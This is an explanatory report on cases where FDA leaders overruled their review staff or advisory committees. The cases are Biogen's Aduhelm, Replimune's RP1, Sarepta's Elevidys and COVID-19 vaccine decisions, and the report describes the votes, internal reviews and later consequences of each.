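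### The briefing document and the vote

For an advisory committee meeting, the company and the FDA normally write separate briefing documents, so that members can compare the company's case with the agency's assessment. For the meeting on November 6, 2020, the FDA and Biogen wrote one together. Only the FDA's cancer office had done this before, nine times, after first reaching agreement among its own staff. This time the statisticians first saw a draft two or three days before their comments were due, at least a month after the neurologists and Biogen had started writing. Massie's dissenting review appeared in a second appendix, beginning on page 246. In October, FDA staff had asked Biogen to move an FDA-written paragraph into the company's own section.

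The committee's 11 voting members had four questions to answer:

| Question | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does Study 302, viewed without regard to Study 301, provide strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does Study 103, a small early trial, support that conclusion? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Has Biogen presented strong evidence that the drug affects the underlying biology of Alzheimer's? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
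| Taking all the evidence together, is it reasonable to treat Study 302 as the primary evidence that the drug works? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

The fourth vote was the committee's answer on approval, and nobody voted yes. None of the questions concerned accelerated approval, which would have depended on whether removing amyloid was "reasonably likely" to help patients. RAPS reported after the approval that Dunn had told the committee the FDA was "not using the amyloid as a surrogate for efficacy". Members therefore had no reason to debate using it that way.

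Public Citizen (2020), a consumer advocacy group, wrote to the FDA in December that the close collaboration with Biogen had "dangerously compromised the independence and objectivity" of the reviewers. CDER's director, Patrizia Cavazzoni, asked the center's policy office to investigate. In a review dated May 30, 2021, the office found the contacts with Biogen appropriate, given the severity of the disease and the odd pair of results, but concluded that the joint document was the wrong choice when FDA staff disagreed so strongly.

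The internal review also found that the disagreement had moved up the agency far too late, despite CDER's Equal Voice policy. The neurologists told the investigators they had not grasped how far apart the two sides were until about ten days before the briefing package was due. The statisticians said they had been raising the same issues at formal meetings all along. Dunn remembered discussing the statistical review with the head of the statistics division, who did not remember the meeting. The neurologists had also committed to finishing the review by December, which left little time to postpone the committee meeting and settle the dispute first.

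### How a refusal became an accelerated approval

CDER's senior officials took up the dispute at two sessions of the Medical Policy and Program Review Council, on March 31 and April 7, 2021. The council's members included Cavazzoni; Peter Stein, who headed the Office of New Drugs; and Ellis Unger, who had opposed approving eteplirsen five years earlier. The neurologists and the clinical pharmacologists, who study how the body responds to different doses, argued for approval, while the statisticians argued against it.

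The council agreed that Study 302 was positive and Study 301 negative, but did not think Study 302 could support approval when an identical trial had failed. One member, citing the biomarker data, considered the evidence sufficient, but most of the others did not. Members generally recommended a third trial designed using the lessons of the first two. One warned that mistakenly approving aducanumab would be worse than mistakenly refusing it, because millions of people might take a drug that did nothing for them and could harm them.

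Then one senior leader, whom the minutes do not name, suggested accelerated approval with a required trial afterwards. The official argued that patients with an irreversible disease were willing to accept some uncertainty and that the approach had worked well for cancer drugs. The council did not discuss the idea further because nobody had presented it as an option.

Accelerated approval had been the fourth item on the neurologists' list in June 2019, but the FDA had reviewed the application for full approval for nine months before it changed course in three weeks. Cavazzoni held a briefing on April 26, and two days later the FDA told Biogen that it was considering accelerated approval. The released files describe no internal discussion after April 26, according to Fierce Biotech's *New FDA papers reveal internal split over Biogen's Aduhelm approval*. On June 7, 2021, the FDA approved the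 drug under the brand name Aduhelm without going back to the advisory committee. Dunn signed the letter to Biogen, and Cavazzoni and Stein published statements supporting the decision. The same day, Dunn sent the committee's chair a memorandum, *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer's disease*, explaining the decision and thanking the members for their "candid discussion and feedback" (Dunn, 2021).

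The FDA explained that the drug had substantially reduced amyloid plaque in every trial and that this was reasonably likely to benefit patients. But in one of those trials, Study 301, the high dose removed plaque and patients did no better than on placebo, so relying on plaque did not solve the problem of the failed trial. The statisticians had told the council that even in Study 302 there was little or no correlation between how much plaque a patient lost and how the patient fared. The pharmacologists replied that comparing individual patients can mislead. They had found a strong relationship when they compared groups of patients, and data from other drugs of the same type showed it too.

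### Who overruled whom

The FDA's leaders overruled the advisory committee and the statisticians, but nobody overruled the neurologists. Among the statisticians, Fierce Biotech lists objections from Massie and from Sylva Collins, the head of the Office of Biostatistics. Dunn's office had signatory authority over the application, and Dunn had favored approval since 2019, though he had to accept a different ground for it.

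This made aducanumab a different kind of dispute from eteplirsen, where Janet Woodcock had gone against the reviewers and every manager between them and her. In 2021 Cavazzoni, who had succeeded Woodcock at CDER, had to choose between two branches of her own center. Dunn reported to her through Stein, while the statisticians reported through the Office of Translational Sciences, so she was the lowest-ranking official with authority over both. She also followed part of the council's advice, since the FDA did not grant the standard approval that most members had opposed. But it made the third trial they wanted a condition to meet after the drug was on sale.

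The FDA could have asked the committee about accelerated approval before deciding, since it had listed that pathway as a possibility nearly two years earlier. The best defence of the procedure is that the committee and the statisticians had rejected a different claim, that Biogen had proved a clinical benefit, and accelerated approval does not require that proof. Alzforum, a news site for Alzheimer's researchers, quoted Cavazzoni's explanation that the pathway is for cases where officials expect a benefit "despite some residual uncertainty", which is a fair account of the law.

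### Resignations, the label and Medicare

Three members of the committee resigned within weeks of the approval. One of them, the Harvard physician Aaron Kesselheim, called it "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history".

The first label allowed doctors to prescribe Aduhelm for anyone with Alzheimer's disease, although the trials had enrolled only people in its early stages. Biogen's staff had doubts about the label, but the House committees found that the company planned not to "push back". *And Then There Were Three* (Karlin-Smith, 2021) reports that Woodcock, by then the acting commissioner, said issuing broad labels was standard policy for the Office of Neuroscience. A month after the approval, the FDA revised the label to recommend starting treatment only in patients with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia. It gave Biogen until August 2029 to finish the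 confirmatory trial.

Biogen priced the drug at $56,000 a year and later cut that roughly in half. Several hospitals and insurers declined to provide or cover it, and 2021 sales came to $3 million. In April 2022 Medicare, the federal insurance program that covers most older Americans, restricted payment to patients in approved studies. Medicare's chief medical officer said this did not signal a general policy against accelerated approvals, according to Citeline's *Medicare Restrictions On Aduhelm Do Not Signal Broad Concern With Accelerated Approvals*. Some Alzheimer's specialists opposed the restriction, including Cummings (2022) in *Public Policy Should Foster Alzheimer's Treatment Availability*. Biogen had argued that the restriction would leave patients little choice but to join trials in which they might get a placebo, as quoted in NeurologyLive's *Biogen Withdraws Aducanumab Application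 to EMA Shortly Following CMS National Coverage Determination*. Biogen withdrew its European Union application in April and dismantled most of its sales operation for the drug in May.

Medicare could not reverse the FDA's decision, but it limited the effects. Medicare decides whether a treatment is reasonable and necessary for its patients, so it could demand the evidence of benefit that the FDA had allowed Biogen to supply after approval.

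In December 2022 the House committees published their staff report. They found that the FDA had worked unusually closely with Biogen, failed to document many of its contacts with the company and misrepresented the range of its scientists' views in the joint briefing document. They recommended that the agency record all substantive contacts with companies and set rules for joint documents. CDER's internal review had made similar recommendations in May 2021, and the agency was still putting them into effect 15 months later.

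The health department's Office of Inspector General took longer and looked at more drugs, reporting in January 2025 on how the FDA had used accelerated approval for a sample of 24. It raised concerns about aducanumab, eteplirsen and Makena, a drug for preventing premature birth. FDA reviewers or outside advisers had doubted the evidence for each. The inspector general recommended that the agency document its meetings with companies and define which applications must go to its internal council on accelerated approval. The sample suggests that the FDA's handling of aducanumab was unusual but not unique.

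Biogen gave up the drug in January 2024. It said that it was shifting resources to other Alzheimer's treatments and that the decision was unrelated to safety or effectiveness. It also ended ENVISION, the confirmatory trial, before the trial could show whether the high dose worked.

### What the later amyloid drugs showed

In July 2021 Dunn, Stein and Cavazzoni defended their decision in a medical journal article, *Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer Disease*. The strongest evidence in their favor came later, from other drugs. In September 2022 Biogen and its partner Eisai announced that lecanemab, another antibody against amyloid, had slowed decline in a trial of 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's. On the same 18-point scale, patients on the drug worsened by 0.45 points less over 18 months than patients on placebo, a slowing of 27 percent. The FDA gave lecanemab full approval in July 2023.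 A third antibody, Eli Lilly's donanemab, also slowed decline in a large trial, and the FDA approved it in July 2024. According to Citeline's *Aduhelm Shows Need For More FDA Transparency On Approval Decisions, Surrogate Endpoints*, CDER's leaders were already citing the lecanemab results to defend amyloid as a surrogate about 20 months after they approved Aduhelm.

These results make Dunn's view of amyloid look much better than it did in 2021. They also make Study 302's result more believable, since its 0.39-point effect is close to lecanemab's. But Roche's gantenerumab, another antibody against amyloid, failed in two large trials in 2022, so reducing plaque did not guarantee a benefit. How much plaque a drug removes, and how quickly, may matter.

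The later trials also could not settle whether aducanumab itself worked. Lecanemab's developers ran the kind of large trial the council had wanted from Biogen, and its result was clear enough that the FDA did not need to explain away a failure. The critics' worry about side effects remained, because all of these drugs can cause brain swelling and bleeding. The benefit on the scale is small enough that doctors still disagree about whether patients notice it.

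### Replimune: two refusals and a committee

RP1, which Replimune now sells as Tudriqev, is a genetically modified herpes virus for treating melanoma. Doctors inject it into tumors, where it kills cancer cells and is meant to provoke the immune system into attacking tumors elsewhere in the body. Patients also receive nivolumab, an existing drug that blocks PD-1, a protein that restrains immune cells. Replimune applied for approval to treat patients whose cancer had progressed despite a PD-1 blocker, and the FDA's biologics center, CBER, reviewed the application.

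The evidence came from IGNYTE, a trial in which all 140 patients with this kind of melanoma received both treatments. The company reported that tumors shrank substantially or disappeared in 33.6 percent of them, and that half of these responses lasted more than two years. The FDA refused the application in July 2025 and again in April 2026. *Summary Basis for Regulatory Action* (Liang, 2026) attributes the refusals to the trial's design. The trial had no comparison group, so the reviewers could not tell how much of the effect came from the virus and how much from nivolumab. The patients' earlier treatments varied widely, so past studies offered no reliable benchmark. The reviewers also distrusted how the investigators had measured the responses.

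The third objection was that the virus might have shrunk the injected tumors directly without helping the immune system attack the others. In 53 percent of the patients who responded, doctors had injected every tumor used to measure the response, or there had been no measurable tumor at the start. Doctors had also performed 115 invasive procedures on the tumors of patients who responded, some of which removed tissue before the next assessment. When the FDA looked only at the 91 patients with at least one uninjected tumor, the response rate fell to 24.2 percent and the median duration of response fell from 24.8 months to 14.1.

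Replimune agreed with the FDA on how to resubmit, according to Pharmacally's *Replimune Aligns with FDA on RP1 Resubmission Path in Advanced Melanoma*, and resubmitted on June 2. The new application added three-year survival figures but, according to Liang, no substantial new evidence that addressed the earlier objections. This time the FDA took the application to an advisory committee, three days before its target date.

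On July 30 the committee voted 10 to 3 that the trial's results were "evaluable and clinically meaningful", in Replimune's (2026) wording. Sundeep Agrawal, of the FDA's cancer center, had told members that the response and survival data were hard or impossible to interpret and that nobody had shown an effect beyond the injected tumors. Many of those who voted yes accepted much of this criticism. One of them, the radiologist Lawrence Schwartz, said, "This is messy data" (BioSpace, *Replimune overcomes 'messy data' to secure positive adcomm vote for melanoma therapy*). The patient representative, Diane Aronson, voted no because the results troubled her.

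Three things largely persuaded the majority, according to FDA Law Blog's *The FDA AdComm Reboot* (2026): patients had few other options, those who testified described a devastating disease, and a randomized confirmatory trial was well under way. Liang adds that members found the mechanism plausible and saw that tumors had shrunk at sites doctors had not injected. The first three reasons bear on how much uncertainty to accept, not on whether the trial had measured the response correctly. The FDA asked about both in a single question, which made it harder to tell how many members thought the reviewers were wrong about the measurements.

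### The approval of August 6, 2026

The FDA granted accelerated approval a week after the vote. It said it based the approval on the response rate, supported by the duration of the responses and manageable side effects. BioSpace's *Third time's the charm for Replimune as melanoma drug earns FDA greenlight* quotes a statement by Karim Mikhail, CBER's acting director, emphasizing how few options patients had.

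The primary clinical review team still recommended refusal, because Replimune had not fixed the problems listed in the earlier letters. The Office of Therapeutic Products and its Office of Clinical Evaluation, which sit above the team, overruled it after considering the committee's advice and the flexibility that accelerated approval allows. Other reviewers, including the clinical pharmacologists, supported approval. The published memorandum does not name the directors who signed it, so it does not show who made the final decision.

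Liang's memorandum presents the reviewers' objections prominently, whereas the joint briefing document on aducanumab did not do so for the statisticians' objections. But the memorandum's account of the evidence is inconsistent. Early on, Liang describes the approval as made "with full acknowledgment of the remaining uncertainties", while the closing assessment treats the drug's effectiveness as established. The reviewers had disputed whether it was established, and the memorandum does not answer their objections one by one.

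The committee gave the FDA's leaders independent support for departing from their reviewers, which they did not have for aducanumab, but the evidence still had no comparison group. In both cases, senior officials approved a drug for a serious disease with few treatments, and the committee's view prevailed only when it matched theirs. The FDA usually follows its committees, but these two cases do not show that it defers to them consistently.

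Replimune must now finish IGNYTE-3, a trial that will randomly assign about 400 patients to the combination or to a treatment their doctor chooses, and compare how long they live. The company has until September 2030 to complete the trial and until March 2031 to report the results. The trial enrolls only patients whose melanoma has progressed despite a PD-1 blocker and a CTLA-4 blocker, another kind of immune drug. The approval also covers patients who have never taken a CTLA-4 blocker, who made up more than half of the patients in IGNYTE.

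## Elevidys, 2023–2026: a center director approves a gene therapy against three review teams' advice

Before RP1, CBER's leaders had overruled their reviewers on a gene therapy, Sarepta's Elevidys. It treats Duchenne muscular dystrophy, as does eteplirsen, the Sarepta drug that the FDA approved in 2016. Peter Marks, then CBER's director, approved Elevidys in June 2023 for boys aged 4 and 5, and a year later for nearly all patients aged 4 and over. Both times the clinical, clinical pharmacology and statistical review teams recommended against approval. In 2025 two teenagers died of liver failure after receiving Elevidys, and the FDA later narrowed the approval.

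### A third of the normal protein

Duchenne patients lack a working dystrophin gene. The full gene, the largest known in humans, is too big for the adeno-associated virus (AAV) that Sarepta uses to carry a replacement into muscle cells. The company therefore built a much shorter gene, which makes micro-dystrophin, a protein about a third the size of normal dystrophin. A single infusion carries the gene to the muscles.

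Sarepta again modeled its treatment on the shortened dystrophin of Becker muscular dystrophy. In 1990 researchers described a Becker patient who was missing 46 percent of the protein and was only slightly affected. But Mike Singer, the FDA's clinical reviewer for Elevidys, and Xiaofei Wang, its clinical pharmacology reviewer, pointed out in *BLA Integrated Clinical and Clinical Pharmacology Review Memorandum* (2024) that micro-dystrophin lacks some of the parts that this patient's protein had kept.

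This made the argument different from the one over eteplirsen, which had been about a tiny amount of dystrophin. Boys who received Elevidys in its largest trial had micro-dystrophin levels averaging 34 percent of the normal dystrophin level, so the amount was no longer the main problem. The reviewers doubted that an engineered protein would do the work of the natural one.

In December 2018, FDA staff told Sarepta that they did not accept micro-dystrophin as a surrogate endpoint reasonably likely to predict benefit, and they repeated their doubts in 2020, 2021 and 2022. At a 2022 meeting, Sarepta argued that the FDA had already granted accelerated approval to drugs, such as eteplirsen, that produce shortened forms of dystrophin. The staff answered that these forms differ from one another and that each would need its own justification.

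The infusion also provokes antibodies against the virus, and these react to related viruses too, so a boy for whom Elevidys fails will probably never be able to receive a better gene therapy of the same kind.

### Boys aged 4 and 5

Sarepta applied in September 2022 with three small studies, only one of which had a placebo group. In that one, Study 102, researchers randomly assigned 41 boys aged 4 to 7 to Elevidys or placebo and scored them on the North Star Ambulatory Assessment, a 34-point scale of movements such as standing up, hopping and climbing a step. The boys who received Elevidys did not do convincingly better than those who received placebo. When analysts split the group by age, the 6- and 7-year-olds showed no benefit, but the 4- and 5-year-olds gained 4.3 points on Elevidys and 1.9 on placebo. Only eight of the 4- and 5-year-olds with usable data had received Elevidys.

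Marks pushed for an advisory committee meeting, according to BioPharma Dive, and urged the reviewers to consider videos of boys before and after treatment. The clinical and statistical reviewers replied that they could not determine from the videos whether micro-dystrophin was a suitable surrogate, as Citeline's *Let's Go To The Video* reports. On May 12, 2023, after families publicly showed such videos, the committee voted 8 to 6 for accelerated approval in patients who could walk. Some of the eight said they worried about the strength of the clinical evidence.

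The three review teams still recommended a complete response letter. They considered the analysis of the younger boys exploratory and insufficient, according to Citeline's *Sarepta’s Elevidys*. Marks overruled them but limited the approval to ages 4 and 5, which was narrower than the committee had supported. He told Sarepta that the age limit was "not up for negotiation", as quoted in Citeline's *Elevidys’ Age-Restricted Indication Not Negotiable, CBER’s Peter Marks Told Sarepta*.

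The center director explained his decision in a *Center Director Decisional Memo* dated June 21, 2023. He agreed with the reviewers about most of the evidence, including that the uncontrolled studies and the comparisons with outside patients did not help in judging the surrogate. He disagreed with them about the younger boys, whose scores had risen along with their micro-dystrophin. He saw a biological reason to look at these boys separately, because boys with Duchenne usually improve until about age 6 and then decline as the muscle damage becomes irreversible. A boy of 5 who waited for a better trial might lose the chance to benefit. He also thought the disease was serious enough to justify a higher risk of approving a drug that does not work.

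The biological reason is plausible, but Marks was applying it to a subgroup that Sarepta had not planned to test, and eight treated boys are too few to establish a correlation. He admitted both weaknesses. The decision was easier to defend because a much larger randomized trial was already fully enrolled, so the FDA could expect to learn that fall whether he was wrong.

### The trial that was meant to settle it

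Study 301, also called EMBARK, enrolled 125 boys aged 4 to 7 who could walk. The investigators gave 63 of them Elevidys and the rest a placebo, and neither families nor doctors knew who had received which. The main measure was the change in the North Star score after 52 weeks. In its 2023 approval letter, the FDA had named an improvement in this score as an example of evidence that would confirm a benefit, and warned that it might withdraw the drug if the trial failed.

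The trial missed its main measure. Boys on Elevidys gained 2.57 points and boys on placebo 1.92. Among the 4- and 5-year-olds, whose results had justified the approval, the advantage over placebo was 1.32 points, compared with 2.4 in the earlier study, and could have been due to chance (P = 0.09). Among the older boys it was 0.06. The timed tests, which were secondary measures, looked better:

| Measure after 52 weeks | Elevidys compared with placebo | 95% confidence interval | P value |
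|---|---|---|---|
| North Star score (main measure) | 0.65 points higher | −0.45 to 1.74 | 0.24 |
| Rising from the floor | 0.64 seconds faster | 0.23 to 1.06 | 0.0025 |
| Walking or running 10 meters | 0.42 seconds faster | 0.13 to 0.71 | 0.0048 |
| Climbing four steps | 0.36 seconds faster | 0.01 to 0.71 | 0.041 |
| Walking or running 100 meters | 3.29 seconds faster | −1.70 to 8.28 | 0.19 |

Sarepta asked the FDA to convert the accelerated approval into a traditional one and to extend it to patients of all ages, whether or not they could walk. Thomas Zhou, the FDA's statistical reviewer, found no substantial evidence for either request. Singer and Wang recommended another complete response letter. Their memorandum lists three supervisors as concurring, the most senior of whom was Nicole Verdun, who ran the Office of Therapeutic Products. BioPharma Dive reported that three review teams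 and two senior officials favored rejection.

### The second override

In June 2024 Marks granted traditional approval for patients aged 4 and over who could walk, and accelerated approval for those who could not. He explained his reasons in a second *Center Director Decisional Memo*.

| Issue | Marks | The reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Failed main measure | Other measures that matter to patients can still show a benefit | The trial did not confirm the benefit, as the 2023 approval required |
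| Timed tests | Several improved, and the FDA had approved other Duchenne drugs on two of them | Sarepta had no plan to control for chance findings, so the P values mean little |
| Size of the effect | Small, but enough to help a boy keep walking or climbing stairs | Of unclear importance even if real |
| Micro-dystrophin | In 17 boys, higher levels went with faster walking and climbing | Two randomized trials had failed to show that boys who made it did better |
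| Patients who cannot walk | The drug works the same way in them, and six declined less than expected | No suitable data, because only eight had received it and none had a control group |

The dispute over the timed tests was partly statistical. Researchers normally decide in advance how to treat the secondary measures if the main one fails, so that they don't mistake chance results for real effects. Sarepta had not done this, and Singer and Wang considered the resulting P values so misleading that they left them out of their review.

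Even so, luck probably doesn't explain all the results. Study 301 had nine measures of physical function, and multiplying the P value for rising from the floor by nine, a crude correction, still gives about 0.02. That correction allows only for the measures Sarepta listed. The evidence is weaker for the 10-meter test, where Zhou found that the Study 102 result had gone in the opposite direction. Marks was probably right that Elevidys helped some boys. The reviewers thought so too, writing that the benefit might be confined to a subset of patients whom nobody could yet identify.

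He was less convincing on whether the effect was large enough to matter. He compared it with published thresholds for the smallest yearly change that patients would notice, and concluded that Elevidys fell a little short on the 10-meter test but was well above the thresholds for rising from the floor and climbing steps. His figure for rising from the floor, 0.4 per second, lies outside its own confidence interval of 0.02 to 0.07. He presumably meant 0.04, which is less than twice the threshold of 0.023. For climbing, he compared 0.16 steps per second with a threshold of 0.035 "tasks" per second. If a task is the whole four-step climb, the effect is 0.04 tasks per second, barely above the threshold. On these readings, both results still exceed their thresholds, but by far less than in his memo.

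Marks was also right that the FDA had approved two other Duchenne drugs based on these tests, but the makers of those drugs had chosen the tests as their main measures in advance. One of the drugs, givinostat, also had a larger effect than Elevidys. Over 18 months, the time boys took to climb four steps increased by 1.25 seconds on givinostat and 3.03 seconds on placebo.

His case for patients who could no longer walk was much weaker and conflicted with his own memo of the year before. In 2023 he had written that older boys might benefit less because their muscle damage was irreversible, and that a useless infusion would deprive them of a later gene therapy they had little time to wait for. He had also dismissed the uncontrolled Study 103. In 2024 he relied on six boys from that study. Their arm function fell by 3.8 points, compared with 6.3 points in 54 untreated patients from another study.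 The new trial enrolled only boys who could walk, so it could not resolve his earlier concerns about the others. He required a randomized trial in patients who could not walk, due to finish by May 2027, but Sarepta could sell them the drug in the meantime.

The review staff rewrote the label as Marks directed. Singer and Wang added a comment that he was "overriding the review team's recommendation" and that the team had not reviewed his memo. Marks would have made the final decision on any formal appeal inside CBER.

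### The deaths and the halt in shipments

Two teenage boys who could no longer walk died of liver failure after receiving Elevidys, one in March 2025 and the other in June. In mid-June Sarepta stopped supplying the drug to patients who could not walk. A third death followed in a Sarepta trial of a different gene therapy, for limb-girdle muscular dystrophy, which affects the hips and shoulders.

By then Marks had left the agency, and Vinay Prasad, an oncologist who had publicly criticized the Elevidys approvals, had succeeded him at CBER. On July 18 the FDA put Sarepta's limb-girdle trials on hold and asked the company to stop all shipments of Elevidys, including those to boys who could walk. Sarepta could refuse the request, and did. To force a halt, the FDA would have had to suspend the license. Three days later the company agreed to pause shipments.

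On July 28 the FDA told Sarepta that it could resume shipments to patients who could walk. The agency had been investigating the death of an 8-year-old boy in Brazil and had concluded that Elevidys did not cause it. Prasad left the FDA on July 29, after attacks from conservative commentators, and returned less than two weeks later. The agency gave a safety reason for resuming shipments, and limiting them to patients who could walk fit the evidence, since both boys who died of liver failure had lost that ability, though the timing may raise the suspicion that criticism hastened the decision.

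In November 2025, the FDA added a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, about acute liver injury and liver failure to the label and restricted the drug to patients aged 4 and over who can walk, as BioSpace's *Sarepta’s DMD Gene Therapy Staves Off Disease Three Years After Treatment* reports. This reversed the part of the 2024 decision that had rested on the surrogate and left the traditional approval in place.

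Early in 2026, Sarepta reported that over three years the treated boys in Study 301 had declined about 70 percent more slowly on two timed tests than untreated boys outside the trial. The company could no longer compare them with the placebo group, because those boys had received Elevidys after the first year. Marks had dismissed this kind of outside comparison in 2023, and it still has the same weakness.

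Sarepta (2026) is also testing whether sirolimus, which suppresses the immune system, can prevent liver injury in about 25 patients who cannot walk. It hopes to regain approval for this group and expects results by the end of the year. Elevidys brought in $102 million in the first quarter of 2026, but sales were falling when the company appointed a new chief executive in July, according to *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO* (Fidler, 2026). Prasad and Marty Makary, the commissioner at the time of the halt, have since left the FDA for good. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies, quoted in BioSpace's *Sarepta secures early 2027 FDA decision for Duchenne drugs*, thought Prasad's and Makary's successors might be more lenient toward drugs for rare diseases.

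### Which harms the reviewers foresaw

The reviewers knew that Elevidys injured the liver, but they did not predict that it would kill anyone. In Study 301, 26 of the 63 boys on Elevidys had acute liver injury, compared with 5 of the 62 on placebo. Most cases were mild, and no boy's liver failed. Singer and Wang called the safety data acceptable for such a serious disease, and Marks agreed with them on this point.

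The reviewers' data could not have ruled out a risk of death. Researchers had treated 156 boys and none had died, but the true risk could still have been as high as about 2 percent. Only eight of the patients in the data could not walk, and for that group the risk could have been as high as 31 percent. Doctors also set the dose by weight, so a patient of 70 kilograms receives more than three times as much virus as the average boy in Study 301. The reviewers saw no sign that larger doses caused more serious side effects, but very few of the patients were that heavy. Singer and Wang noted how little safety data there was on patients who could not walk, as did Marks.

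The reviewers and Marks disagreed about whether Elevidys works, and the deaths do not show that the reviewers were right about that. A drug can cause rare deaths and still be worth taking for a fatal disease if it helps enough. The reviewers argued that even modest risks were too high without a proven benefit, and the deaths showed that the risks were much larger than anyone had assumed. If the FDA had followed the reviewers' recommendation, patients who could not walk would have received Elevidys only in trials, so fewer of them would have been exposed.

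The harm the reviewers did warn of is harder to see. Boys who received Elevidys without benefit have probably lost the chance to receive another AAV gene therapy, but nobody can count them because nobody knows which boys the drug helped.

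## COVID-19 vaccines, 2020–2026: leaders overrule the vaccine office in both directions

The reviewers whom Marks overruled on Elevidys belonged to CBER's gene therapy office. The center's vaccine office (the Office of Vaccines Research and Review) clashed with higher officials three times over COVID-19 vaccines and once over an influenza vaccine. In 2020, the White House wanted the option to authorize a vaccine sooner than the FDA's scientists would support. In 2021, the Biden administration wanted booster doses for more people than the office's two leaders thought needed them. Starting in 2025, officials under Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. narrowed or held back vaccines that the office was ready to approve or review.

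### Two months of follow-up

In June 2020 the FDA told manufacturers that a COVID-19 vaccine should prevent at least half of the cases that would occur on a placebo. That guidance covered full licenses, but the companies planned to start with an EUA, which requires less evidence. President Trump was saying that a vaccine could be ready before the election on November 3, and the FDA had already authorized hydroxychloroquine and plasma on thin evidence. In September, CBER therefore drafted a second guidance on what it would expect before authorizing a vaccine.

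The most contested line called for at least half the participants to be followed for at least two months after their last dose. Serious side effects of vaccines usually appear within about six weeks, and a shorter trial might have measured only the strong protection of the first weeks. Pfizer, which was ahead of its competitors, had started its main trial on July 27 with two doses three weeks apart, and could not meet this standard until the third week of November.

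The FDA sent the draft to the White House budget office, which at that time had to clear significant guidance from federal agencies. Trump said on September 23 that the White House "may or may not" approve it. On October 5 the *New York Times* reported that his chief of staff, Mark Meadows, was blocking the guidance and objected to the two-month provision. The next day, the FDA included the two-month standard in an appendix to the briefing papers it posted for its vaccine advisory committee's October 22 meeting. The White House cleared the guidance within hours. Trump called the rules a "political hit job" on Twitter.

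This worked because the budget office reviewed guidance but not the papers an agency gives its outside advisers, and because the FDA could apply the standard without the guidance. Guidance isn't binding. It describes what the agency will look for, and companies could already read that in the appendix. A company that applied with one month of data would have had to explain the shortfall to the committee in public.

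CBER also set the standard before any company had results. In the plasma case, the low legal test had let officials authorize a product without contradicting their reviewers. Once the two-month rule was public, authorizing a vaccine after one month would have visibly departed from it. The companies had little reason to resist, since nine of them had pledged on September 8 to wait for solid evidence from large trials, and they needed a wary public to accept the shots. Marks had said in August that he would resign if the government pushed through a vaccine that was unsafe or ineffective.

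The officials above CBER kept their legal powers, and the health secretary could in principle have authorized a vaccine himself. He would have had to go against a published standard and probably act without an application, because Pfizer's chief executive announced on October 16 that the company would not apply before late November. Pfizer applied on November 20, the committee voted 17 to 4 in favor on December 10, and the FDA authorized the vaccine on December 11. Meadows reportedly told Hahn that day to authorize it by the evening or resign, though Hahn disputed that account. Even if it is accurate, the pressure sped up the decision by hours, after the two months of data were in.

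### Boosters announced before the review

On August 18, 2021, the government's senior health officials, including Woodcock, the acting FDA commissioner, announced a plan to offer booster shots to all adults from the week of September 20, starting eight months after a person's second dose. The plan was conditional on the FDA's review, but Pfizer had not yet completed its application. As in the eteplirsen case, the reviewers knew what outcome their superiors wanted before they wrote their reviews.

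On August 31 the FDA disclosed that the director of the vaccine office, Marion Gruber, and her deputy, Philip Krause, would both leave that fall. Press reports linked their departure to the booster plan. Two weeks later they and a group of international scientists argued in *The Lancet* that the evidence did not show the general population needed boosters, because protection against severe disease was holding up. The FDA had disclosed the departures three weeks before it authorized any booster for the general public, when the administration had announced only a plan and a date. CBS News' *RFK Jr.'s FDA officials overrode career staff to limit COVID shots* reports that Marty Makary, the commissioner in 2025, nonetheless often cited Marks's decision to clear boosters as the cause of the two officials' "ouster".

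The advisory committee met on September 17 to consider Pfizer's request for a booster for everyone aged 16 and over. Pfizer's trial had given a third dose to only about 300 people, and the company relied heavily on data from Israel, which had started boosters that summer. Members worried about myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle that the vaccine occasionally causes, mostly in young men. They voted 16 to 2 against the request. The FDA then asked them a narrower question, and they voted 18 to 0 for an EUA covering people 65 and over and those at high risk of severe disease.

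On September 22 the FDA authorized boosters for those groups and for adults whose work or living situation often exposed them to the virus. The committee had not formally voted on this last group, although members had supported including health workers in an informal FDA poll. The director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), Rochelle Walensky, then recommended boosters for people with workplace exposure even though her own advisers had voted 9 to 6 against it.

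On November 19 the FDA extended the Pfizer and Moderna boosters to all adults without convening the committee. It said that members had already discussed boosters at length and that the new requests raised no questions that would benefit from more discussion. The evidence had improved since September. Pfizer had reported a trial of about 10,000 people in which 5 people who got the booster caught COVID-19, compared with 109 on placebo, and millions of Americans had received a third dose.

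The new trial showed whether a booster prevented infection in the short term. The committee had also been concerned about whether a healthy young man gained enough to justify the risk of myocarditis. That question was harder to answer, because a trial of 10,000 people is too small to measure a rare side effect, and it would have been worth another meeting. The FDA had followed its advisers' vote in September, but two months later it reached nearly the outcome they had rejected, without asking them whether the new data had changed their minds.

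### The pause on Novavax's vaccine

In 2025 the pressure was in the opposite direction. Novavax's COVID-19 vaccine contains a protein from the virus, while Pfizer's and Moderna's use messenger RNA (mRNA) to instruct the body's cells to make the protein. The Novavax shot had been available in the US under an EUA since July 2022. The company applied for a full license covering everyone aged 12 and over, and the FDA was due to decide by April 1, 2025. Days before that deadline, Marks was forced out over disagreements with Kennedy, according to Fortune (2025).

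On the due date, the chair of the review committee, Edward Wolfgang, completed a *Summary Basis for Regulatory Action* (Wolfgang, 2025) recommending approval for ages 12 and up. The same day, CBER's interim acting director and another official, whose identity is redacted in the published copy, asked for a pause, according to the FDA's *Addendum to the Summary Basis for Regulatory Action* (2025). CBS News reported that Wolfgang attributed the later changes to requests from Vinay Prasad, who became CBER's director in May, and Tracy Beth Høeg, special assistant to the commissioner. That places the commissioner's office in the negotiations over who could get the vaccine, but it doesn't prove who ordered the pause. Prasad could not have ordered it because he had not yet joined the agency.

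The addendum lists what followed:

| Date in 2025 | Step |
|---|---|
| April 1 | Two senior officials ask staff to pause the approval |
| April 4 | The FDA tells Novavax by phone that it has concerns and needs more information |
| April 17 | CBER asks for a new clinical trial after approval |
| May 7 | Prasad discusses a narrower use with the company |
| May 9 | CBER asks for a label with the narrower use |
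| May 16 | Novavax formally changes its application, and the FDA approves it |

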